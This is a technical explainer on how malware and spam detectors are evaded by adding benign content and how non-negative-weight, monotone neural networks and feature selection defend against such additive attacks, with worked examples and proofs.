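# Non-negative-weight networks in malware and spam detection, and what monotonicity implies for verifying them

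## How malware and spam evade detection by adding harmless content

Malware detectors and spam filters give each incoming file or message a score and flag it when the score reaches a threshold. Most learn their scoring rule from examples that analysts have labelled malicious or benign. The rule normally raises the score for some properties and lowers it for others. In an *additive attack*, the attacker adds content with properties that lower the score and leaves the malicious content in place. Spammers were already doing this in 2004, and it still works against many detectors. One remedy is to train a *non-negative network*, a neural network whose connection weights are all zero or positive, so that adding content cannot lower the score.

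### Features, weights and scores

A piece of code called the *feature extractor* first turns the file or message into a list of *features*, which are measured properties such as whether an email contains the word "thesis", whether a program imports a certain function, or how many fonts a PDF declares. The scoring rule uses only this list. Many feature lists consist only of ones and zeros. Much of this research relies on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) reports that DREBIN contains 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious, with 545,333 possible yes/no features. The average app has about 48 of those features, so almost every entry in its list is zero, which leaves about half a million features an attacker could try switching on.

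The simplest scoring rule multiplies each feature by a *weight*, adds up the results, and adds a constant, the *bias*. For example, a spam filter might use four words, with weights of +2 for "prize", +1.5 for "claim", −1 for "meeting" and −0.8 for "thesis". The bias is −2, and the filter flags any message that scores 0 or above. A message containing "prize" and "claim" scores 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5, so the filter flags it. If the spammer keeps the original text and adds "meeting" and "thesis" at the bottom, the score drops to 1.5 − 1 − 0.8 = −0.3 and the message passes.

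The negative weights in this filter are useful because they let through legitimate mail, such as the real email from a university about a thesis prize. In naive Bayes, for years the standard method for filtering spam, a word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam therefore gets a weight of about −1.1.

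A neural network repeats the weighted sum many times. Each neuron takes the outputs $x_i$ of the previous layer, computes $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ with its own weights and bias, and applies a fixed function to the result. Inside the network this function is usually the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative sums with zero. The last neuron of a detector often uses the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 becomes 0.5, so the threshold would be 0.5, and the two spam messages above would score 0.82 and 0.43.

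In a network with several layers, a feature has no single weight, because its effect depends on what else the file contains. Adding harmless content can still help malware evade detection. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces this weakness to the first layer, which sums one learned contribution per feature, so contributions from benign features can cancel those from malicious ones before any later layer receives them.

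### Measuring a detector's errors

A *false positive* is a benign item that the detector flags, and a *false negative* is a malicious item that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The two errors are not equally harmful. In the spam experiments in *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues penalized the filter 1 point for letting a spam message through and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate one.

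Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, says little when malicious items are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be 95.7% accurate on DREBIN. Researchers therefore report other numbers:

- *Recall*, or detection rate, is the share of malicious items that the detector flags. It means little without the false positive rate, the share of benign items flagged.
- *F1* combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are malicious: $2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 benign ones. Recall is 0.90, but the 100 false alarms pull precision down to 0.47 and F1 to 0.62.
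- *AUC* is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random malicious item scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

All of these measure a detector's performance on files that nobody has altered to evade it. For attacks, the equivalent measure is the *evasion rate*, the share of correctly flagged malicious samples that an attack causes the detector to classify as benign.

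### Why this differs from fooling an image classifier

Most research on fooling neural networks concerns images. The attacker changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the natural measure of an attack is the distance between the altered image and the original. Malware differs in several ways, most of which help the defender.

Malware authors want malicious files to pass as benign. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) point out in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* that an honest author has no interest in having a benign app flagged, so the errors that matter are malicious files classified as benign. Dalvi and colleagues had already assumed this in their definitions, which let the adversary alter only malicious items. The assumption is reasonable, but Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2018), in *Towards Adversarial Malware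 Detection*, describe an attacker who wants enough false alarms to make the detector useless to its owners.

Malware has to run as well as evade detection. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) notes that changing an arbitrary byte of a program will most likely break it. File formats, however, have plenty of room for content that the program never uses. Attackers therefore add content, which is safe, rather than remove it, which could break the program. Spammers are less constrained, because no machine has to execute their messages and they can reword a pitch as long as it still sells the product.

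The size of the change hardly matters, however, which helps the attacker. The victim opens a program without inspecting its bytes, so one that has doubled in size may look the same. Fleshman and colleagues compare this to an attack on an image in which the attacker can add unlimited pixels outside the visible frame. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) also find a cap on the number of changed features less relevant for real malware than for images, but they add that an altered file may need to look plausible if a human analyst opens it. Spam again falls between malware and images, because the recipient reads the message and would notice a thousand stray words.

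So a defender has to consider every altered input an attacker can produce by adding content to the original file, however much it differs from the original.

### From good words to Android apps

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and an adversary who knows the filter completely. They tested on Ling-Spam, which holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. Swapping words for synonyms, which is not an additive attack, got 408 through. A filter they designed to account for the adversary's best move missed only 93 under the word-adding attack. But it requires knowing how much each change burdens the attacker, and they concede that in practice neither side knows the other's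 parameters.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages, one with naive Bayes and one with logistic regression (which they call maximum entropy), and measured how many words an attacker had to add to get half of the blocked spam through. Without access to the filter, an attacker needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against logistic regression. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 29 and 9 words respectively, but finding them took more than 60,000 queries. Adding random dictionary words made messages look *more* like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them.

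The logistic regression filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, with 31% fewer false negatives on ordinary mail, yet adding nine words was enough to defeat it. Lowd and Meek attribute this to its weights. They rescaled both filters so that added words with weights totaling −1 would get the median blocked spam message past the threshold. On that scale, the most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the logistic regression filter, where a single word could therefore supply nearly two thirds of the total needed. Training had found words that very strongly indicated legitimate mail, which helped the attacker as much as it helped accuracy. The only remedy they knew was frequent retraining, which restored the filters in their tests but requires the defender to retrain faster than spammers find new words.

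The next target was PDF files, which can carry malicious code and tolerate a great deal of extra material. Fleshman and colleagues, citing the survey by Maiorca and colleagues, report that nine out of ten papers on evading PDF detectors used attacks that only add content. The exception also deleted and replaced content, which required running each altered file in a sandbox to check that the malware still worked. Some of the additive attacks instead insert a small malicious payload into a large benign document. They exploit the same assumption, that enough harmless material outweighs the harmful part.

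The best-known PDF result is an attack on PDFrate, a detector that its makers ran as a public online service. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov took 100 malicious files and inserted content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate's feature extractor counts. PDFrate had scored all but three of the files at 100%, and the insertions lowered the median score to about 33%. The attack worked even though Šrndić and Laskov could set only about a sixth of the 202 features freely and increase another sixth, and PDFrate had been trained on the same files. PDFrate classifies files by a vote among 1,000 decision trees, so the problem is not limited to neural networks and other models that add up weights.

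Fleshman and colleagues count three separate works that attacked MalConv, a neural network that reads a Windows program's raw bytes, by adding content to malware. Real attackers do the same. Microsoft reported in 2019 that they "routinely" add clean features to malware, and that digital signatures are a common example. The LockerGoga ransomware came with a certificate from a trusted authority, which a detector can easily mistake for evidence that the program is harmless. By the time of the report, Microsoft had deployed models that ignore clean features, alongside its ordinary models.

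For Android, Grosse and colleagues trained their own neural networks on the DREBIN dataset and modified malicious apps only by adding entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Up to 85% of the malicious apps then passed as benign. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could strip out such additions beforehand, for instance by checking for permissions that the app never uses. Their own attack transplants working code from benign apps into malicious ones. On a dataset of about 170,000 apps, it evaded both the original DREBIN detector and a version hardened against evasion. The attack took a few minutes per app on average.

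### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker changes

Each of these results is hard to interpret without its *threat model*, which states what changes the attacker can make and what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the detector, including its features, weights and training data. A *black-box* attacker cannot see inside the detector and can at most submit files and observe the verdicts, though Maiorca and colleagues point out that even this attacker usually has some idea of what kind of features the detector uses. Many real cases fall between the two.

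White-box attackers are rare in practice. Researchers test against them because the result is a worst case, and a defence that withstands them does not depend on secrecy. Secrecy seems to add little protection. In Šrndić and Laskov's attacks on PDFrate, knowing part of the feature set caused most of the drop in the median score, bringing it to about 33%. Also knowing the training data and the type of model lowered it further, to about 28%.

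Threat models also differ in what the attacker alters. In a *feature-space* attack, the researcher edits the numbers that represent a file and checks whether the verdict flips, while a *problem-space* attack requires an actual file that still works. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) explains that the first is much easier because it only changes numeric values, but the new values may not correspond to any possible file, which researchers call the inverse feature-mapping problem. For example, one of the algorithms that Šrndić and Laskov used set a file's size to −426,760 bytes. Features also depend on one another, so adding an author's name to a PDF changes the file's size and the relative positions of everything in it.

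An attack can do far more damage in tests on feature lists than it does with actual PDF files. PDFrate's makers devised an attack on its most important features and tested it only on feature lists, where it severely damaged detection. Šrndić and Laskov reproduced that result, but when they built the corresponding PDF files, the attack was close to useless.

A feature-space success rate is an optimistic estimate of what an attacker can achieve, and Herzog and colleagues treat it as only a theoretical upper bound. For a defender, working in feature space simplifies verification. If no permitted change to the feature list can flip the verdict, no file that produces such a change can flip it either, so the defender doesn't have to work out which files would still run. But the permitted changes have to include everything that additions to a file can do to its features, and additions sometimes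 lower a feature's value. In PDFrate, inserting a second author field could cut the recorded length of the author's name from ten characters to three, because the extractor tended to keep only the last name it found.

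## How non-negative weights make a detector's score monotone

A detector's score $f$ is *monotone* if it never decreases when any feature increases, that is, if $f(x) \le f(x')$ for any two feature lists $x$ and $x'$ with $x_i \le x'_i$ for every feature $i$. The score can stay the same when a feature increases, so it need not depend on every feature. If adding content to a file never lowers a feature, a monotone detector that flags the original file also flags every version with content added. Non-negative weights are the simplest way to get a monotone score.

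### One layer: the bias as required evidence

A simple detector scores a file as $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, where every feature $x_i$ is zero or positive. If no weight is negative, the weighted sum cannot fall below zero. Fleshman and colleagues point out that the bias $b$ must then be negative, because otherwise the detector would flag every file. It flags a file when $\sum_i w_i x_i \ge |b|$, so $|b|$ is the amount of malicious evidence it requires.

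In the four-word spam filter described earlier, the constraint sets the negative weights for "meeting" and "thesis" to zero and leaves +2 for "prize", +1.5 for "claim" and the bias of −2. The real email about a thesis prize now scores 2 − 2 = 0, so the filter flags it. Training can no longer let that email through by giving "thesis" a negative weight, but it can make the bias more negative. With a bias of −3, the email scores −1 and passes, while spam containing both "prize" and "claim" scores 0.5, whatever other words the spammer adds. However, spam containing only "prize" now passes too. Benign examples therefore still affect the detector during training, because they determine how much evidence it requires, but benign features have no effect on the score of a new message.

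### Several layers: the proof

The same property carries over to a network of any depth. Consider one neuron, which receives values $g_1(x), \dots, g_n(x)$ from the previous layer and computes

$$h(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\, g_i(x) + b\Big), \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is an activation function that never decreases, such as the ReLU or the sigmoid. Suppose every $g_i$ is monotone, and compare two feature lists with $x \le x'$ in every entry.

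1. Each incoming value satisfies $g_i(x) \le g_i(x')$, by assumption.
2. Multiplying both sides by $w_i \ge 0$ preserves the inequality. A negative $w_i$ would reverse it.
3. Adding up the terms preserves it too, and so does adding $b$ to both sides, whatever the sign of $b$.
4. Applying $\sigma$ preserves it, because $\sigma$ never decreases.

So $h(x) \le h(x')$, and the neuron is monotone. The first layer's inputs are the features themselves, so its outputs are monotone in the features. The second layer's outputs are then monotone too, and so on up to the score. Wang, Gao and Pajic (2020), in *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems*, state this as a theorem for ReLU networks. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, derive it from the rule that a composition of monotone functions is monotone.

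The sign of a weight matters only in step 2, so the biases can remain unconstrained. A bias sets how much input a neuron needs before it responds. Without negative biases, a network would have trouble expressing a rule such as "flag this only if both features are present".

The result also follows from adding up the paths from a feature to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its activations, and the sum of these products is the rate at which the score changes with the feature. If no weight or slope is negative, that rate can't be negative, so increasing the feature never lowers the score.

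### A network with three inputs

A small network makes this concrete:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2 + x_3), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 - 1.$$

The detector's weights (1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 0.5) are all positive, and two of its biases are negative. It flags a file when the score is 0 or more. For a file with features $(1, 1, 0.5)$, the first neuron gives $h_1 = 1$ and the second gives $h_2 = 2.5$, so the score is $1 + 1.25 - 1 = 1.25$.

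Raising $x_3$ from 0.5 to 1 lifts $h_2$ to 3 and the score to 1.5. Raising $x_1$ to 2 instead lifts $h_1$ to 2 and the score to 2.25. No increase in any combination of inputs can bring the score below 1.25, since neither hidden neuron's value can fall and the score adds them with positive weights. Removing evidence can lower the score. If the attacker can reduce $x_2$ to 0, $h_1$ drops to 0, $h_2$ to 0.5, and the score to −0.75. Microsoft likewise says that adding clean features cannot evade its monotone malware models, so an attacker would have to remove malicious ones.

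An empty file, with all three features at zero, scores −1. No file with non-negative features can score lower, so the threshold must be above −1 for the detector to classify any file as benign.

When the features are yes/no, a network of this kind can express only certain rules. If the threshold were 0.5 and all three inputs were 0 or 1, the network would flag a file exactly when $x_2$ is present together with $x_1$ or $x_3$. Alex Kouzemtchenko notes in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* that a fully constrained network with one output is equivalent to a monotone Boolean function, a rule built from "and" and "or" without "not". Such a network cannot express a rule like "A and B but not C means malware", which an attacker could defeat by adding C.

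### Why constraining only the last layer can fail

Fleshman and colleagues write that the method also applies to a neural network with a sigmoid output if the last layer's weights and the values entering it are non-negative. For a network that reads a list of features, this condition is too weak. Take one hidden neuron and one output neuron:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{score} = h - 0.5.$$

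The last layer has a single weight of +1, and the ReLU ensures that its input is never negative, so the network meets the condition. A file with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ scores 0.5, and the detector flags it. Once the attacker adds $x_2$, the hidden neuron outputs 0, the score drops to −0.5, and the file passes. The last layer can only add up the evidence that reaches it, and the hidden neuron has already cancelled that evidence. Fleshman and colleagues avoid this problem in their own implementation by applying the constraint to every layer.

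This is the first-layer cancellation that Herzog and colleagues found in the Android network of Grosse and colleagues. They also describe a second way to lose evidence, called accumulation, in which added features activate neurons that lower the malware score in later layers, without any cancellation inside the network. Preventing both in such a network requires non-negative weights in every layer.

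### Training under the constraint

Ordinary training changes each weight in whichever direction reduces the errors on the training set, so a weight can become negative. The simplest remedy is clipping, which sets every negative weight to zero after each training step. If a step would move a weight from 0.02 to −0.03, clipping makes it 0, and a later step can still raise it. Fleshman and colleagues clipped weights with a built-in option in Keras, a programming library for neural networks. Wang and colleagues also suggest replacing negative weights with random numbers close to zero.

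The alternative is to train a free parameter $\theta$ of any sign and compute the weight from it with a function that is never negative. A common choice is the *softplus*, $w = \ln(1 + e^{\theta})$. *CANN-EUCLID* (2026), a paper on networks that model how materials deform, explains that this substitution removes the constraint from the training problem, so standard training algorithms can handle it. Sartor and colleagues list the absolute value and the square as the typical choices.

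Clipping and softplus both guarantee a monotone score, but they produce slightly different detectors. Clipping produces weights of exactly zero, so the detector ignores most benign features. Softplus weights are always positive, so even a parameter of −5 gives a weight of about 0.007. This doesn't help an attacker, because adding features then raises the score slightly, but a large benign program with thousands of features could get a somewhat higher score as a result.

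Initial weights need more care in a non-negative-weight network than in an ordinary one. In an ordinary network, about half the initial weights are negative, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sums stay moderate. Without negative weights, this cancellation is lost and the sums can become large. Sartor and colleagues warn that with bounded activations such as the sigmoid, poorly chosen initial weights can leave neurons on the flat part of the curve, where the gradient is close to zero and learning is slow.

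A softer approach allows negative weights but adds a penalty for each one to the training objective. Kouzemtchenko tried this, hoping to recover accuracy, but his best penalized network did worse than the strictly constrained one on every measure. He suspected that small negative weights remained and later layers were magnifying them. A first-layer weight of −0.01 adds almost nothing to the penalty, but if the next layer multiplies it by 100, the path to the score has a weight of −1. He tried penalizing the neurons' outputs and the individual products inside each sum instead, without significant improvement. Other methods penalize the network if its score falls as an input increases, but they check this only at the training examples. Sartor and colleagues object that this enforces monotonicity only near the training data, which is a serious weakness in a security product because the attacker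 chooses the inputs.

### Pooling, normalization and the output

The proof covers weighted sums and activations, but real networks contain other parts. *Max pooling*, which keeps the largest of several values, preserves monotonicity because the maximum can't fall if none of the values falls. The sigmoid at the output also preserves it, since an increasing function changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

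*Batch normalization* is less straightforward. This common training aid rescales each neuron's sum $z$ to

$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{s} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $z$ (fixed once training ends) and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Fleshman and colleagues, who kept it in their image classifiers, argue that it does not break the constraint because it amounts to a new bias and a rescaling of the weights. That is correct only if $\gamma$ is not negative. A negative $\gamma$ flips the sign of every weight entering the neuron, and ordinary batch normalization leaves $\gamma$ free. Wang and colleagues added batch normalization to their non-negative networks precisely to soften the constraint, and they saw occasional violations of monotonicity as a result. A detector that needs the guarantee should constrain $\gamma$ as well or leave batch normalization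 out.

A softmax output layer can make the score non-monotone even when no weight is negative. Many classifiers have one output per class and convert the outputs $v_1, \dots, v_K$ into probabilities with the *softmax*, $e^{v_i} / \sum_j e^{v_j}$. Suppose a detector has a "malicious" output $v_M = 2x_1$ and a "benign" output $v_B = 3x_2$. With two classes, the softmax probability of "malicious" equals the sigmoid of the difference $v_M - v_B$, here $2x_1 - 3x_2$, so the second feature has an effective weight of −3. An attacker who adds $x_2$ to a file with only $x_1$ lowers its malware probability from 0.88 to 0.27 without reducing the malicious output $v_M$.

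Requiring non-negative weights in a softmax last layer does not restrict what the layer can compute. The softmax depends only on differences between outputs, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Any negative weight can therefore be raised to zero if the other classes' weights for the same input rise by the same amount. Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, studied the constraint as a way to make networks easier to interpret. According to Fleshman and colleagues, they also proved that a non-negative network with a softmax output has an equivalent unconstrained form, so there is little reason to expect it to resist attacks better than an unconstrained network.

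A malware detector can avoid the problem by having a single output for "malicious" and treating a file as benign when there isn't enough evidence that it is malicious. For image classifiers with many classes, Fleshman and colleagues gave each class its own sigmoid output. This helped against some attacks but failed against stronger ones, and the researchers call the multi-class case a weakness of their approach.

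### MalConv: monotone without ordered inputs

So far, "more" of a feature has meant something. MalConv, the network that reads a Windows program's raw bytes, has no such features. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, but byte 200 is not more of anything than byte 100, and its meaning depends on whether it belongs to an instruction, a piece of text or an image. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, designed the network around this fact and around the freedom with which the parts of a program can change places. In the version that Fleshman and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

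1. The program extends every file to 2,100,000 positions by filling the remainder with a special end-of-file value, 256.
2. An *embedding*, which is a learned lookup table, replaces each byte with eight numbers. This way the network doesn't treat nearby byte values as similar.
3. A *gated convolution* applies 128 filters to successive windows of 500 bytes. Each filter computes two weighted sums over the window, squeezes one of them through a sigmoid, and multiplies the two. The sigmoid acts as a gate that lets more or less of the other sum through.
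4. *Global max pooling* keeps each filter's largest value over all 4,200 windows, wherever in the file it occurred.
5. A fully connected layer combines the pooled values, and a sigmoid turns the result into a score.

The layer-by-layer proof does not apply to this network as a function of its bytes, because the lookup table does not preserve the order of the byte values. The gate would also invalidate the proof, even with non-negative weights. For example, if the first sum is −2 and the gate rises from 0.1 to 0.9, their product falls from −0.2 to −1.8.

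Its resistance to appended bytes has to come from the last two steps. Write $\phi_j(s)$ for the value of filter $j$ on window $s$. The pooled value is

$$r_j = \max_{s}\, \phi_j(s),$$

taken over all windows in the file. Appending new windows leaves the old ones as they were, and the maximum over a larger collection is never smaller. So every $r_j$ stays the same or rises. If all weights after the pooling are non-negative, the score can't fall. The embedding and the filters may contain weights of any sign, because a window that looks benign cannot lower the maximum that another window has set. An ordinary MalConv has the same max pooling and is still easy to evade. Its last layer can give negative weights to filters that respond to benign content, so appended bytes that excite those filters bring the score down.

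Herzog and colleagues prove this property for sets of Android features instead of windows of bytes. Their detector, MalSets, converts each feature into a list of numbers with an unconstrained network, takes the maximum in each position, and applies a single linear layer with weights kept positive by a softplus. If it summed the numbers instead, the positive weights would not be enough to make the score monotone, because a benign feature with negative numbers could cancel a malicious one. Summing keeps the score monotone only if the numbers are never negative, for example after a ReLU.

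For MalConv, the argument has gaps at the end of the file. The window where the original file ends also contains padding, which appended bytes overwrite. A file that grows to fill the whole input also loses its all-padding windows. Fleshman and colleagues traced the few successful evasions of their non-negative MalConv to the padding, which the network had learned to associate slightly with malware, probably because the malicious training files were shorter on average. They propose fixing the padding's embedding at zero. This removes the padding's own signal, but appended bytes could still lower a filter's value in the one window they share with the end of the original file.

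Fleshman and colleagues also expect the defence to work when an attacker inserts bytes between functions instead of appending them. The max-pooling argument doesn't support this in general. The windows sit at fixed positions 500 bytes apart, so an insertion whose length is not a multiple of 500 regroups all the later content into different windows.

### Non-negative, monotone and partially monotone

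Non-negative weights are one way to make a detector's score monotone. They guarantee it when the activation functions never decrease, but a score can also be monotone without them. Sartor and colleagues note that a network whose weights are all zero or negative is monotone if it has an even number of layers, because every second layer undoes the reversal made by the layer before it. Wang and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a neuron with a negative weight outputs 1 for every input, so the weight has no effect.

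The constraint therefore excludes many monotone functions along with the non-monotone ones. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, call what remains a very restrictive subset, since non-negative ReLU networks can represent only convex functions. There are other ways to build a monotone score:

- *Boosted trees* add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which asks whether certain features exceed certain values. The training program rejects any split that would give the lower output to files with more of a feature. Each tree is then monotone, and so is their sum. Íncer Romeo, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, used a monotone classifier to stop attackers from evading detection by adding features, and Herzog and colleagues include its boosted-tree form among their baselines.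 Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tested both monotone trees and monotone networks.
- A *lattice* stores scores at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. It is monotone if the stored scores never fall from one grid point to the next along any feature. Liu and colleagues report that networks built from lattices need a large number of parameters to perform well.
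- A *min-max network* takes maxima and minima of weighted sums with non-negative weights. In theory it can approximate any monotone function, but Liu and colleagues say it does not work well in practice.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to the log that a program produces while it runs, rather than to a fixed list of features. A new line in the log cannot lower the malware probability, so a program that has crossed the threshold stays above it even if its later behavior is harmless. This suits a detector that has to classify a program while it is still running.

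Often only some of the features need the guarantee. Liu and colleagues split the inputs into a group $x_\alpha$ and the rest, $x_{\neg\alpha}$, and call $f$ *partially monotone* if

$$f(x_\alpha, x_{\neg\alpha}) \le f(x'_\alpha, x_{\neg\alpha}) \quad \text{whenever } x_\alpha \le x'_\alpha,$$

with the other inputs held fixed. This is the usual situation outside security. Of the five datasets on which Sartor and colleagues test their networks, one has 280 features, and only 8 of them call for monotonicity. In a detector, the free group could hold features that the attacker cannot influence, which may then count as evidence that a file is benign.

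Making the first-layer weights on $x_\alpha$ and all weights in later layers non-negative is enough to build such a network. The first-layer weights on the other inputs can have any sign. In the three-input network above, a fourth feature could enter the first neuron with a weight of −1, giving $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_4 - 1)$. The score would still be monotone in $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, but not in $x_4$. Raising $x_4$ can lower the score, so the defender has to be right that the attacker cannot raise it while adding content.

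Some features should only ever lower the score. Sartor and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of an input reverses the direction of its effect, so the network can take $-x_i$ in place of $x_i$ and keep its weights non-negative. For a yes/no feature, $1 - x_i$ has the same effect and avoids negative inputs. Reversal suits features that additions can only reduce, such as the length of the shortest section in a program. Adding sections can only raise the negative of that length, so the guarantee still holds. Reversing "has a valid digital signature" would break the guarantee, because attackers can add a signature, which would then lower the score.

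## When a monotone score guarantees that additions cannot hide malware

Non-negative weights guarantee something about the score, but the attacker works on files. To conclude that added content cannot hide malware, a defender needs two premises:

1. Every change the attacker can make leaves each feature equal or higher.
2. The score is monotone.

If both premises are true, a flagged file stays flagged after a change. The premises also apply to the altered file, so it stays flagged after any number of further changes. Training with non-negative weights ensures the second premise. The first concerns the feature extractor and the attacker, and training cannot make it true.

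### The formal argument and its converse

Gimenez and colleagues state the argument for programs instead of feature lists. Let $M$ be the set of transformations available to the attacker, such as adding a section or importing another function. Write $P \preceq_M P'$ if some sequence of these transformations turns program $P$ into program $P'$. Many pairs of programs are unordered because neither can be turned into the other. Two different programs can also precede each other, for instance when the attacker can swap a system call for an equivalent one and swap it back.

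Let $\phi$ be the feature extractor, $f$ the score and $\tau$ the threshold. The detector is *robust* against $M$ if, whenever $P \preceq_M P'$,

$$f(\phi(P)) \ge \tau \;\Longrightarrow\; f(\phi(P')) \ge \tau.$$

The detector is robust if $f$ is monotone and $\phi(P) \le \phi(P')$ whenever $P \preceq_M P'$ (their Proposition 1). To prove this, suppose $P \preceq_M P'$ and the detector flags $P$. Then $\tau \le f(\phi(P)) \le f(\phi(P'))$, so it also flags $P'$. Robustness in this sense is not evidence of accuracy. A detector that flags every program is robust, and malware that the detector initially misses remains undetected unless the attacker's changes happen to raise its score to at least $\tau$.

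Proposition 2 is the converse. It splits the scoring by any robust detector into two stages, using functions $g$ and $h$ chosen so that every program $P$ keeps its score:

$$f(h(g(\phi(P)))) = f(\phi(P)),$$

where $f \circ h$, which applies $h$ and then $f$, is monotone. Here $g$ turns the original features into new ones, and $f \circ h$ is a monotone detector that takes the new features and returns the same scores as before.

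This is less surprising than it sounds, because one valid choice of $g$ is the old detector itself. The old score is then the only new feature, and the monotone detector outputs it unchanged. This construction works for any detector, robust or not. Robustness is supposed to guarantee premise 1 for the new feature, but the published proof has a small gap. It assumes that the attacker's changes never lower a robust detector's score, whereas the definition only requires the score to stay at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the definition allows an attack to lower the score from 0.9 to 0.8. Using the verdict (0 or 1) instead of the score as the new feature closes the gap, because no permitted change can turn a robust detector's 1 into a 0.

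The converse means that requiring a detector to be monotone doesn't rule out any robust detector, provided the features can first go through a suitable transformation. But the proof builds that transformation from an existing robust detector, so it doesn't help anyone find one. It also doesn't show that an accurate robust detector exists for a given threat model. Nor does it justify using a monotone network trained on the *original* features, because that network may be far less accurate than a monotone network trained on better ones.

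### Features that additions can lower

Gimenez and colleagues call a feature monotone if the attacker can only increase it, and fragile otherwise. Many standard features are fragile. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes histograms of the characters in a file's readable strings. Suppose 100 of a program's 1,000 characters are the letter "x", a share of 10%. If the attacker adds 1,000 characters, none of them "x", the share drops to 5%. The count of "x" would have been safe, since it stays at 100. Shares always total 100%, so one cannot rise without another falling, and premise 1 can never hold for a whole histogram.

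Similarly, a feature that records which system calls follow one another can disappear when the attacker inserts a harmless call between them.

The padding in non-negative MalConv, which the network scores as slightly malicious, is a less obvious case. It in effect acts as a feature that measures how far a file falls short of the size limit, and every addition lowers that feature. When Fleshman and colleagues appended content to 1,000 malicious files, 0.6% evaded the detector. These were small files, in which the appended section made up half of the result, and they had reached the detection threshold only with the padding's small contribution. The same files still evaded detection when the researchers replaced the appended content with random bytes, so the evasion came from the loss of padding rather than the choice of content.

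Substitution breaks premise 1 in a way that is easier to repair. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a program that calls `CreateFileEx` in place of `CreateFile`, which lowers the `CreateFile` count by 1 and raises the `CreateFileEx` count by 1. A single feature that counts both calls together would not change.

Packing is harder to handle because it hides most of what a feature extractor could have read in the original file. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and wraps it in code that restores the original when it runs. Fleshman and colleagues left packing out of their threat model and pointed to the usual remedy, which is to run the program in a controlled environment and take features from its behaviour. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) notes that the attacks of that period were based on the assumption that an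 attacker can only add features, even though whole-file transformations such as packing already existed.

For spam, the first premise, that attackers only add features, fails if spammers reword their messages, which they are free to do. The synonym swaps that Dalvi and colleagues tested remove features as well as adding them. Fleshman and colleagues therefore claim a solution only for added "good words" and treat rewritten messages as a separate problem.

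### Sorting features by what an attacker can change

A defender can keep only the features that satisfy premise 1. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* describes the most systematic attempt. The researchers used only yes/no features and asked, for each category, whether an attacker could easily switch the features on, off, both, or neither. They dropped any feature that an attacker could switch both ways, including the network addresses a program contacts, the metadata in its header, and the names of the markers that some malware sets to avoid infecting a machine twice. They kept 8 of 13 categories, one only in part, and roughly 100,000 of 200,000 features.

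The researchers kept some features only after changing them. A program can import a function when it starts or load it while running, and an attacker can easily exchange one for the other, so they merged the two into one feature per import. They replaced counts with thresholds, such as "opened at least 32 files". An attacker could have switched off a feature like "opened 32 to 63 files" by opening a 64th file. They also merged the separate features for each packer into a single feature for any packer, since an attacker can change packers at will.

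These decisions depend on what counts as easy. Using the packer feature means assuming that an attacker who already packs malware has a reason to continue. *Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary tree-based detector flagged 89% of a sample of packed malware but only 66% of the same files unpacked. If a detector counts packing itself as evidence of malware, an attacker may have a reason to stop packing.

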